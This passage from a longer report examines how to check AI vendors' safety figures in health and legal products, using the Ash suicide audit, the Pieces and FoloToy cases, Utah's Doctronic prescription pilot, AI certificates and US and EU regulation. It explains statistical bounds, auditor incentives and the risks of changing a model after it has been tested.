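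The stricter rule in December could have hidden more failures, since the judge had to flag a conversation three times out of four before a clinician might see it. A later version of the paper eases this concern somewhat by reporting that none of the 318 conversations flagged only once or twice in September was a failure. All three September failures had received at least three flags, so the December rule would have caught them too. But the fall from three failures to none doesn't show that Ash improved. If it still failed in 3 of every 45 confirmed cases, there would be a 9% chance of seeing no failures in 35.

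In *Chatbot Safety*, Insel (2026), a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, found the results reassuring. He compared them with human care, in which many people who later die by suicide deny any such intention when a clinician asks. He also repeated the warning that the figure is a lower bound. His column also raises a problem with how the audit defines success. Ash passed if it gave the user crisis resources, but Insel knows of little evidence that displaying a hotline number helps. In the one study he cites on this, about a third of users said they would follow through, and nobody checked how many did.

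### Choosing what to divide by

The same three failures can produce very different rates:

| Three failures out of | Rate |
|---|---|
| 20,000 sampled conversations | 0.015% |
| 800 conversations the judge flagged | 0.38% |
| At most 536 that the classifier caught or the clinicians confirmed | 0.56% or more |
| 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed | 3.75% |

All four are correct, but they measure different things. The first mostly covers conversations about ordinary worries, where there was no crisis for Ash to miss. The last covers how well the conversational model did when the classifier failed and the judge noticed. A parent would probably want to know how often Ash fails a user who is at risk, and none of the four measures that directly.

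The later version of the paper tries to account for risks the judge may have missed. Clinicians read 600 conversations chosen at random from the 20,000, without knowing how the judge had rated them. They found six that involved a risk. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis resources in each. Stamatis and colleagues apply the rule of three to the 600 and report an upper bound of 0.5%.

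That bound covers all conversations, and only 1% of the sample involved any risk. A chatbot that failed in half of at-risk conversations would fail in about 0.5% of all conversations, right at the limit. The chatbot succeeded in all six at-risk conversations in the sample, but that is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% in such conversations. To lower that 39% bound to 1%, clinicians would need about 300 at-risk conversations, and at this rate they would have to read 30,000 random ones to find them.

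The main audit makes a failure rate as high as 39% hard to believe. Ash handled 77 of the 80 cases that the classifier had missed, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate in such cases at about 9%, provided that the judge misses few risky conversations. The paper estimates that the 20,000 conversations contained between 3 and 5.5 failures, allowing for risky conversations that the judge might have missed. This assumes that Ash does as well in those conversations as in the ones the judge caught, but vague or coded language could cause both Ash and the judge to miss the risk.

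Slingshot published the judge's full instructions, which makes these figures easier to question than a final rate alone would be. The instructions tell the judge not to flag urges to self-harm if the user is actively resisting them and has ways of coping. A stricter clinician might want to review those conversations too, and could find more failures.

The later version also handles the three failures better. The January version described them as "edge cases" rather than true misses. The revision counts them as failures in every figure and describes 0.38% as a rate within the audit's own process. The audit covers only suicide and self-harm, so it can't support a claim that Ash handles delusions or mania well. The revision doesn't close this large gap, which the January version had acknowledged.

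### Choosing what to compare with

In January, Stamatis and colleagues compared Ash with three OpenAI models, and Ash did better than all of them on tests of dangerous questions. The later version adds models from three other companies, and the lead looks less even:

| Test | Ash | GPT-5 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers to high-risk questions about suicide | 0% | 33.6% | 0% | 0% |
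| Harmful replies about self-harm and suicide | 0.4% | 12% | 12.5% | 8.2% |
| Harmful replies about eating disorders | 8.4% | 18% | 35.1% | 40.1% |
| Harmful replies about drugs | 9.9% | 31% | 4.1% | 19.8% |

In the wider comparison, two general-purpose models did as well as Ash, the specialised model, on the high-risk questions, and DeepSeek did better than Ash on questions about drugs. Ash still had the lowest overall rate of harmful replies. A reader of the first version could reasonably have concluded that only specialised training prevents direct answers to high-risk questions, which these results contradict. There is no sign that Slingshot chose OpenAI's models because they would do badly, and ChatGPT is an obvious rival to compare with Ash.

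Slingshot has more control over its product than most small vendors do, because it trained its own model for Ash on therapy transcripts and similar material. Tech Brew (2025) quotes an investor who contrasts this expensive route with slightly adjusting someone else's model. The company has raised $93 million. It can decide when its model changes, and it can train away a fault that an audit reveals. The pharmacy firm could copy the audit's design, but its provider might alter the serving software or a safety filter before the firm publishes the results. The firm therefore needs to tie its published results more closely to a particular configuration than Slingshot does.

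### Fewer than one severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, a firm would need about 300,000 independent summaries without a severe error to support that figure. At five minutes per summary, checking them against patients' records would take one clinician 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work.

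A busy hospital product might produce 300,000 summaries fairly quickly, but checking them is much harder. A company might count complaints instead. If doctors notice and report one severe error in ten, then 300,000 summaries without a complaint support only the claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the advertised rate. An LLM judge would make checking cheaper, but the company would first have to show how many severe errors the judge catches.

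The Texas attorney general investigated Pieces and announced a settlement in September 2024. His office said the advertised figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety. At least four large Texas hospitals had been giving Pieces patient data. The settlement carried no fine. For five years, if Pieces advertises such a measure, it has to explain what the measure means and how it calculated the result, or have an independent auditor substantiate it. It also has to tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products.

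Pieces denied any wrongdoing, said it had represented its hallucination rate accurately, and objected that the attorney general's announcement misrepresented the agreement. The settlement didn't establish the true error rate, so the case doesn't prove that the product was dangerous, but it does show why a buyer should ask how many cases a rate is based on. A hospital would struggle to assess a claim of "fewer than 1 in 100,000" without that number. If it knew that doctors had checked 2,000 summaries and found no severe errors, it could calculate a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 670 for the severe error rate.

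The definition matters as much as the count, because a vendor can lower its rate of severe errors by calling more of them moderate.

### A toy that returned after a week

FoloToy's talking teddy bear, Kumma, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, reported that the bear had told testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and had discussed sexual practices in detail. FoloToy stopped selling its products and announced an internal safety audit, and OpenAI suspended the company's access.

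Kumma was back on sale about a week later. FoloToy said it had spent the week on review and testing and had strengthened its safeguards. Its announcement did not include the number of test conversations, what the testers had tried or the failure rate. Parents could not tell whether the company had audited the bear thoroughly or had only spent a few hours checking whether it would still talk about matches.

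A week is enough time to fix known faults, but not to show that serious failures are rare. The consumer group's testers found that the bear's safeguards weakened during longer conversations, so a useful test has to include long ones. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 ten-minute conversations go wrong, FoloToy would need 3,000 conversations without a failure, or 500 hours of conversation. Software could run many of these at once, but someone would still have to check the transcripts. The consumer group had a much easier task, since a single transcript was enough to show that the bear could fail.

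Reports also conflicted about which model the bear used when it went back on sale. According to some, it ran on OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1, although OpenAI had just suspended the company. If the model had changed, any tests on the old one were largely out of date, and if it hadn't, parents were relying entirely on FoloToy's new filters. Without a named configuration, an outsider who bought a bear the following month couldn't know whether it was the product FoloToy had audited.

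### Legal research tools and their error rates

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters both added language models to their legal research tools. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, and Thomson Reuters said its tool avoided hallucinations by relying on the trusted content in Westlaw, its legal database. Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They wrote about 200 legal questions, registered their plan before running the test, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support what it said.

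LexisNexis's tool hallucinated in 17% of its answers and Westlaw's in 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. Retrieval therefore reduced hallucinations but was far from eliminating them. With about 200 questions, the margin of error on the 17% is roughly five percentage points, so the result easily rules out a rate near zero.

LexisNexis answered that its promise applied only to the linked citations. A link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the sentence citing it, so the promise could be true even while one answer in six was wrong or badly sourced. A lawyer who saw "hallucination-free" in an advertisement might not realize that it covered only the links. A vendor has to judge a published claim by what its customers will understand, as well as by its exact wording.

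Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests had found about 90% accuracy, while the Stanford team had found 42%. Both figures could be right, because the Stanford questions included false premises and other traps. Suppose Westlaw's tool correctly answers 95% of ordinary questions and 42% of questions like Stanford's. Its overall accuracy would be 90% if about one customer question in eleven were like Stanford's. Outsiders couldn't check this without the company's questions and grades, but they could read and dispute the Stanford questions.

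Both the products and their underlying models have changed since 2024. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published results for three specialised legal research tools and ChatGPT on about 200 questions. All four answered roughly 80% correctly, compared with about 70% for a group of lawyers. The specialised tools were better than ChatGPT at citing authoritative sources but hardly more accurate. This should worry a small vendor whose main selling point is accuracy, because its customers can buy ChatGPT directly.

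Vendors take part in the Vals tests voluntarily. The largest legal publishers were missing from the 2025 round, so its results can't show whether the two products that Stanford tested have improved. LexisNexis had withdrawn from an earlier round before the results came out. If vendors can leave when they expect a bad score, the average score of those that remain will be higher than the market's.

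### What an informative notice contains

The pharmacy firm could publish its evidence for configuration 15 in less than a page:

> On 25 May we published the plan for this test, with a hash of its 300 sealed cases. On 1 June we ran configuration 15 once on every case, and an outside pharmacist graded the replies. The assistant missed 0 of 300 listed interactions (upper bound 1%) and gave false warnings for 9 of 100 harmless pairs. An earlier candidate, which we did not release, missed 6 of 300 on a different set of cases, all involving brand names. The test leaves out herbal remedies and questions about three or more drugs, which account for about a quarter of dangerous conversations. This notice expires on 31 August, or as soon as anything in configuration 15 changes.

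Without a plan set in advance, a firm can keep testing until it passes by chance. An assistant that misses exactly 1% of interactions has a 5% chance of getting through 300 new cases without a miss. If the firm tries ten such sets and publishes the best result, the chance rises to 40%, and the published figures look the same as those from a single attempt. A dated plan that names the cases, the pass mark and the number of attempts prevents this if someone outside the firm holds a copy.

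The notice gives a separate count of dangerous cases and the share of dangerous conversations that the test leaves out. A chain whose customers buy a lot of herbal medicine would see that the result doesn't cover them.

Reporting the failed candidate makes the firm look worse than a rival that mentions no failures, but it lets the chain warn its pharmacists to check brand names and see that the test is hard enough to reject a bad version. Slingshot's three self-harm cases were similarly useful because readers could judge for themselves how serious the cases were. A cynical firm might publish a few trivial failures and omit the worst one, so the plan should commit the firm to reporting every failure.

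Those in the chain can use the configuration and the expiry date to check whether the notice still applies. Even a careful audit goes out of date. By December 2026, Slingshot's figures came from conversations at least a year old, and a buyer would need to know how much Ash had changed since then.

Publishing the test cases lets other people repeat the test and criticise the grading, but it also lets developers tune their products to the questions. To avoid this, the firm can first publish a hash, which commits it to a particular set of cases without revealing them. When the firm later releases the cases, anyone can check them against the hash. The firm should then write a new sealed set for the next test. It can also use a public test developed elsewhere. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked one such test, the open-source VERA-MH,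 against the judgements of expert clinicians. Several of the researchers work for Spring Health, which sells mental health services, but because the test is open, sceptics can run it themselves.

Real conversations are harder to share. Hull and colleagues published the code for their analysis and offer the numerical data on request, but withhold the transcripts because they are sensitive. The pharmacy firm could likewise withhold its customers' questions and publish invented cases that resemble them.

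Finally, vendors should face a penalty for false claims. Suppose an exaggerated safety figure would bring the pharmacy firm an extra $200,000, and there is a 10% chance that anyone would expose it. The penalty would have to exceed $2 million to make the exaggeration unprofitable on average. An eight-person firm probably doesn't have $2 million, and fines beyond what it can pay add no deterrence. Raising the chance of exposure to 50% would work better, because the penalty would then only have to exceed $400,000.

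Legal risk can also make vendors vaguer instead of more honest. Slingshot launched Ash as an AI for therapy but dropped that description in September 2025, as scrutiny of such products grew. Frederic Reamer, a retired professor of social work who spoke to ClearHealthCosts, suspects that lawyers help companies choose words such as "support" to stay clear of state laws on therapy. A firm that promises only "support" makes no claim that a test could refute. The pharmacy chain can avoid this by asking the vendor to put its miss rate in the contract, with a definition of a missed warning and a refund if the true rate turns out higher. If a firm advertises fewer than 1 miss in 100 but refuses to put that figure in the contract, the chain has good reason to doubt the advertisement.

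## Bringing in outside checks

The pharmacy chain may want someone with no stake in the sale to confirm the firm's figures. Several kinds of outsider could do this, but they examine different things:

| Check | Who pays | What the outsider examines | Version covered | After a model change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's own trial | Buyer | Replies to the buyer's questions | The one running that week | The buyer has to repeat the trial |
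| Commissioned test | Vendor | Replies to the tester's questions | The configuration the tester records | The vendor has to pay for another test |
| State-supervised pilot | The state, plus the vendor for its own doctors | Real decisions about patients | Whatever is running | Depends on the agreement |
| Management certificate | Vendor | Procedures and records | None in particular | The certificate stays valid |
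| Certificate with product tests | Vendor | Procedures and a sample of replies | The one running on the test day | The next scheduled test covers it |
| Regulator's clearance | Vendor, through fees | The vendor's evidence about the product | The one the vendor submitted | A new application may be necessary, unless the regulator approved the change in advance |

A buyer's own trial is the most independent, but it is usually too small to show that failures are rare.

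### Utah's prescription pilot

Doctronic, a startup that offers a health chatbot and video visits with doctors, has used AI to process prescription renewals in Utah since January 2026. In Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, the state agreed not to enforce some licensing rules for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, though it is still titled a draft. The agreement doesn't waive federal law, but KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

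To renew a prescription through Doctronic, a patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records, then asks about side effects, allergies, recent illnesses and other medicines. If a renewal seems appropriate, the system approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. Otherwise it refers the case to a doctor. The agreement permits 192 drugs and excludes controlled substances. One of the permitted drugs is simvastatin, which is dangerous to take with the antibiotic clarithromycin, so the system has to find out whether the patient has just started taking clarithromycin.

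The release has three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals, once a month |

Press accounts describe the phases differently. Fortune (2026) reports that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, which would mean far more checking than the agreement requires.

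If doctors found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous renewals would be 1.2%. If they still found none after 1,250 patients, it would be 0.24%. But 250 patients spread over 192 drugs is an average of 1.3 patients per drug, so phase one could end without any requests for some drugs.

The third phase would be slow to reveal a rare fault. One of Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year. Suppose it approves 2,000 renewals a month and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. Doctors who check 5% of the renewals would see 100 a month, and in about nine months out of ten they would find no dangerous ones.

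Every month Doctronic has to report how many requests its AI accepted and denied, how many of those a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. It also has to report complaints, include excerpts from a random sample of cases, and disclose any harm from a renewal that it learns about. However, it may not learn about every harm, because a patient who goes to hospital with internal bleeding may never tell Doctronic. The state can end the agreement at any time.

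The agreement also lacks pass marks. It lists measures such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't specify how often they must agree before doctors stop checking every renewal in advance. Officials can therefore decide what is good enough after seeing the results.

### What the five-month results leave open

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months, when doctors still reviewed every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives percentages with different denominators. Converted to a common base, they look like this:

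| AI's decision | Doctors' view | In every 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72) | The first doctor agreed | 65.5 |
| | The first wanted more information, but the second agreed with the AI | 4.3 |
| | Neither agreed | 2.2 |
| Refer to a doctor (28) | The doctor agreed with the referral | 19.3 |
| | The doctor thought it too cautious | 8.7 |

The state can say that doctors judged 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate [(65.5 + 4.3) ÷ 72]. The first doctor alone agreed with 91%.

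The press reports don't give the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If each of the 250 patients planned for phase one made one request, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals, and the remaining 3% would be about five cases. The upper bound on the rate at which neither doctor agrees would then be 5.8%, compared with 4.0% if there were 1,000 recommendations.

When neither doctor supported a renewal, they often wanted something like a recent laboratory result, so the renewal wasn't necessarily dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's pilot page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says that none of the disagreements reported in roughly the first three months rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". But 2.2% of 24,000 requests a year would be more than 500 renewals, and in phase three most of them would reach the pharmacy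 without a doctor seeing them.

The 97% figure also comes from a procedure that could only raise the rate of agreement. When the first doctor doubted the AI's recommendation, a second doctor reviewed the case and sided with the AI about two-thirds of the time. Apparently no second doctor reviewed the cases the first had approved. If a second doctor had reviewed those cases and objected to 5% of them, both doctors would have supported only 86% of the recommendations (0.91 × 0.95).

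The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, also reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That claim is hard to assess because the published percentages cover second opinions only on disputed cases. To test it, two doctors would have to review the same random cases independently.

The doctors were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. If the AI didn't ask about a stomach ulcer and the patient didn't mention it, the doctor would probably make the same mistake. The state has since started an independent review, which could settle much of this doubt if its reviewers contact some patients themselves.

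Doctronic's proposal to the state had cited a much higher figure. In a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. The results impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), the department's spokesperson said the AI's prescription recommendations had matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases.

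An urgent-care visit usually deals with a new complaint, while a renewal depends on what has changed since treatment began. The two figures measure different tasks, so the drop from 99.2% to 91% doesn't show that the AI got worse. But the 99.2% figure was weak evidence about renewals, and the state had little other evidence when it signed.

### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In a letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board complained that it had learned of the pilot only after its launch. It also argued that every renewal is a clinical decision, and that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

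The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor still reviewed every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. This is a good answer for phase one, but it doesn't cover phase two, when a patient may have taken the pills before a doctor looks at the case, or phase three, when doctors would review at most one renewal in ten. The board voted unanimously on 21 May to ratify its letter, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

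In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the board to express its own concern and urge it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Doctors have a professional interest in keeping this work, but some of their objections were specific enough to check. The board's chair told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops an ulcer.

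The state had already acted on some of these points. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, concedes that dispensing records lack blood tests and recent diagnoses, and that this information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot targets. The office proposed encouraging patients to share their medical records but not requiring it, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

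It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and asking about bleeding before every renewal of three blood thinners. Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the limit lifted for renewals. The slides for the board list one removed drug and clearer liability terms among the changes to the pilot.

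Clinicians reviewed the drug list before launch but left flecainide on it. The later objections came from people whom neither Doctronic nor the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had chosen. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists both fostering innovation and protecting the public among its objectives.

### The model behind the agreement

Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, describes a system of several AI agents. None of the proposal, the state's memorandum or the state's reply to the board names the underlying model or its supplier, so outsiders can't tell from these documents whether Doctronic trained its own model, rents one or combines several.

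The agreement has no clause on changing the model either. Doctronic has to follow its written proposal, and any amendment needs the office director's written approval. But the proposal doesn't name a model, so it probably doesn't prevent Doctronic from replacing the one it uses. In the proposal, Doctronic even promises to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, which would change the AI. The office could still demand notice of a new model, because the agreement lets it prescribe further safeguards.

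The larger weakness is that the phases depend on the number of patients, regardless of which model version is in use. If Doctronic replaced its model after the 1,250th patient, doctors would check only 5% to 10% of the new model's renewals, although they had checked all of the old one's. A safer rule would return each new model to phase one, or at least test it on several hundred saved cases before it approved any renewals.

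A change of settings could matter as much as a change of model. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, since doctors thought 31% of its referrals were too cautious. Suppose that, for every 100 requests, the tuned system automatically approves ten of the 28 it used to refer, and one of those ten should have gone to a doctor. Unsupported renewals would rise from 2.2 to 3.2 per 100 requests, and the five-month results would no longer describe the system.

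Security researchers got dangerous output from Doctronic's public chatbot, and the reply was that the pilot runs a different configuration. That is a reasonable defence, but outsiders can't check it against the pilot agreement, which doesn't specify a configuration.

The Stanford health policy scholar Michelle Mello warned of this general problem. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, she worries that vendors may make large changes to a tool after its approval, and that these changes may get less scrutiny than the original tool did. Utah has since put her on its advisory group for healthcare AI. But its slides mention checks for model drift (a gradual change in performance) only as part of one possible long-term approach.

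In October 2026 Utah added three pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, more prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce also announced partnerships with third-party evaluators. The value of these evaluators will depend partly on who chooses and pays them.

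### Three certificates

Most small vendors will never take part in a state pilot, but their customers may ask for a certificate. Three are common or becoming so:

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | How the firm manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and responsibilities | Controls over security and, if the firm chooses, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing | Controls over AI agents, including security, safety, reliability and data protection |
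| Tests of the product's behaviour | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Renewal | Every three years, with yearly surveillance audits | Usually a new report every year | Every year, with product tests at least every three months |

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in 2023, has 38 controls, including one on testing AI systems and one on suppliers. An auditor would therefore ask the pharmacy firm whether it has a procedure for testing new models, and look for records showing that the firm follows it. The auditor wouldn't have to test the assistant's answers to questions about simvastatin. Anthropic has been certified under the standard since January 2025, but the certification covers Anthropic's own management of AI, not products that other firms build on Claude.

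SOC 2 is a report that an accountant writes under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of a firm's controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over several months. The auditor checks that the firm tests and approves its own changes to the product. The firm's change records wouldn't include an unannounced change by the model provider, because the firm didn't make it. A SOC 2 report is useful to a pharmacy worried about leaked patient data, but it gives almost no evidence about whether the product's advice is right.

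AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for AI agents. It is the most relevant of the three to the pharmacy firm's claim because it requires tests of what the product does, but the tests are three months apart. A model change the day after a test could affect about 600 dangerous conversations before the next test, unless the firm noticed the change itself.

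The link with insurance could make the standard stricter, since an insurer loses money if it covers bad products. But the link also gives the company a reason to certify many customers. A buyer should ask which harms the policy covers and how many of the tests concerned those harms. The assistant could pass a general test for offensive language and leaked data while missing every interaction on the firm's list.

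### When the examined firm pays

The firm under examination pays for all three certificates, an arrangement that can badly distort the results. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but independent measurements put the figure at 59%.

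The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned their auditors at random, and paid the auditors from a central fund. They sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Checking a smokestack is also simpler than judging a chatbot, which gives a lenient auditor more room to excuse a bad result.

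Weak certificates can also attract untrustworthy firms. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites with and without a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. Dishonest sites had more to gain from the seal, and TRUSTe's requirements did little to keep them out. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised. The company settled for $200,000.

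An auditor that examines management but not the product can miss fraud, as happened with the French firm PIP. PIP made breast implants from industrial silicone that was not approved for medical use, while the German company TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system. TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and never ordered tests of the implants. PIP's founder went to prison for fraud, and TÜV maintained that PIP had deceived it too. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit has a similar gap, since it also examines management rather than the product.

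These cases come from other industries, so they can't show how often AI certificates mislead, but they do suggest cheap precautions. The pharmacy chain could choose the tester and have the vendor reimburse it, or several vendors could pay into a fund that assigns testers at random. Having a second tester repeat some of the work also helps.

### Assurance levels for small firms

Auditors also differ in how much information they can see. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues (January 2026), proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels designed for the companies that train the most capable models. Outsiders can rarely verify these companies' safety claims without confidential information.

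The scale runs from AAL-1 to AAL-4. AAL-1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. At higher levels, auditors get more access and rely less on what the company tells them. At AAL-4, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

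An eight-person firm couldn't pay for an audit on that scale, and it can't give an auditor access to a model it rents. It would still benefit from a scale that tells buyers how closely somebody looked. A cheap version might have three levels, with these rough costs for the pharmacy firm at $100 an hour:

| Level | What the outsider does | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the firm's calculations, a sample of its grades and its record of the configuration (15 hours) | $1,500 |
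| 2 | Also writes 300 secret cases, sends them through the live product and grades the replies (another 60 hours) | $7,500 |
| 3 | Also selects 600 real conversations from the logs, and repeats the secret test after two model changes (another 40 hours) | $11,500 |

The third level costs only about 50% more than the second because the outsider can reuse the secret cases, replacing only those the firm has to see to fix a fault.

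For this to work, the firm would have to give the outsider an ordinary account on the live product and permission to publish bad results. It would also have to report every new model identifier and every confirmed alarm from its own monitoring. After a change, the certificate would lapse until the outsider repeated the test. Even the highest level would leave the model itself unexamined, so an audit of the provider or a component safety case would still be useful.

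### Changes the FDA approves in advance

US law already lets regulators approve some changes before they happen. Since December 2022, the maker of a medical device has been able to include a predetermined change control plan in its application to the FDA. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it describes without applying again.

The FDA's guidance for AI devices divides the plan into three parts. If the pharmacy assistant were a medical device, the firm might fill them in like this:

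- **Description of modifications:** the firm will replace its model snapshot with a newer one from the same provider, for the same users and drugs.
- **Modification protocol:** before each replacement, the assistant must pass 300 new cases with no missed interactions and meet the other limits in the firm's contract. If it fails, the old version stays.
- **Impact assessment:** a new model might miss brand names or change its layout, so the firm will test both and keep its lookup table.

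This suits a planned upgrade well, because the pass mark is set in advance and a small firm doesn't have to file a new application for every model. The firm still couldn't start advising patients directly, because the device must stay within its intended use. If a new model failed the protocol, the firm would have to fix the fault and retest, or apply to the FDA.

Silent changes are harder to fit into the plan, because the firm can't test in advance a change it doesn't know about. It could add its monitoring to the plan and promise that, after detecting a change, it would show only fixed warnings from its lookup table until the assistant had passed its tests again. Whether the FDA would accept that for a rented model is uncertain. The pharmacy assistant might not need FDA approval, because US law exempts some software that supports health professionals who can check the reasons for its advice.

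### How the EU divides the duties

The EU's AI Act puts separate duties on the company that supplies a general-purpose model and the company that builds a product on it. It calls the first the "provider" of a model and the second the "provider" of a system.

Since August 2025, model companies have had to give product makers documentation that helps them understand a model's abilities and limits. Companies with the most powerful models also have to test them for large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The documentation covers matters such as the model's design, permitted uses and technical requirements. It doesn't have to state how often the model fails at a particular task, so it is much less useful to a vendor than a component safety case.

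The vendor has much heavier duties if its product is "high-risk". It has to manage risks, keep records, enable human oversight, and show that the product is accurate and robust enough for its purpose. It also needs a written agreement with its suppliers covering the information and technical access it needs to comply. A large model company has little reason to negotiate this with a firm of eight people, so the vendor may have to accept the company's standard terms.

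For many high-risk uses, the vendor can assess itself. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, checks its own quality system and technical documents, signs a declaration and registers the product. No outsider has to test the product before it goes on sale, although authorities can demand the documents later.

The pharmacy assistant probably wouldn't qualify for this route. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that software can be a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions. Under EU rules, most software that informs decisions about treatment needs an assessment by an outside organisation. The vendor pays that organisation, as PIP paid TÜV. However, EU law has since tightened supervision of these organisations and requires unannounced visits.

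A high-risk product needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change doesn't count as substantial if the vendor planned for it in the original assessment, so a vendor can prepare for model upgrades much as it would in the US. The Act doesn't settle what happens when the model company changes something without telling the vendor. If the change stops the product from meeting the requirements, the vendor will probably have to treat it as an unforeseen modification.

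A small firm may have little to fear from the fines. The maximum fine for a small company that breaches the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is lower. A firm with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €30,000, far less than it might gain from an exaggerated safety claim. The power to take a product off the market is a stronger threat.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Since a model snapshot may last little more than a year, the pharmacy firm will probably have to replace its model at least once before the later date.
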